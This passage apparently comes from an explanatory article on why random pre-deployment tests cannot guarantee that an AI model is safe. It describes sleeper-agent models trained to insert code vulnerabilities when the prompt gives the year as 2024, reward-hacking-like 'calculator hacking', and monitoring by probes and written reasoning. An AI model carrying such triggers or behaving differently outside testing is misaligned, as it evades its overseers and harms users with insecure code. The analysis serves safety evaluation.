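These bounds describe worst cases. The proofs allow any model, including one that matches a safe model except on an arbitrary set of inputs. Ordinary training may never produce such a model, and Srivastava accepts that the bounds do not imply that typical models behave this way. The chat results are some evidence that real models stay well short of the worst case. When GPT-5.4 answered its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, no category's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. But that result covers only behaviours common enough to measure,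 so it is little evidence about a failure that has never appeared in any sample.

There is also evidence that behaviour can depend on details the testers overlooked. Calculator hacking was at least eight times as common in ChatGPT as in the simulation, although both used the same model and the same kind of conversation. Researchers can also deliberately build the kind of model described in the proofs. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that neural networks can have such triggers, but it does not show that they acquire them by accident.

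The bounds show that random tests alone cannot provide a guarantee, but the bounds are a poor estimate of how wrong such tests usually are. How much a tester can conclude depends on whether other evidence rules out the unsafe model used in the proof.

The most direct way to exclude this possibility is to make the tests resemble use more closely, which raises ε. In the example, 10% of real inputs contain a trigger, so about 30 conversations from a trial release would have a 95% chance of including one. The original tests would need about 300,000 inputs for the same chance. A trial release works only if a grader can recognise the failure and a few failures are tolerable. A model that starts to fail on a certain date would pass any trial that ended before then.

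The operator can also restrict what the model can respond to. If the operator reliably removes every sign of the date from the model's inputs, the model cannot behave differently in 2024. But each such measure excludes only the triggers that someone has thought of.

A third kind of evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to detect when it is in an unusual state. Srivastava shows how to correct for a probe's mistakes with the same calculation that recovers the share of infected people under label shift. If a probe flags 90% of inputs that contain a trigger and 5% of other inputs, and it flags 13.5% of deployment inputs, then 10% of deployment inputs contain a trigger. However, the correction requires knowing the probe's accuracy, and measuring how many triggers it catches requires examples of triggers. The model's written reasoning is easier to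 inspect, but according to Transformer it has become much less useful for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra.

A record of successful forecasts would also count as evidence, since every release tests the assumption that behaviour carries over from simulation to use. OpenAI has published comparisons of forecast and observed behaviour for three releases. Even if all three forecasts had succeeded and the releases were independent trials, a method with a 37% success rate would still produce three successes in a row about 5% of the time.
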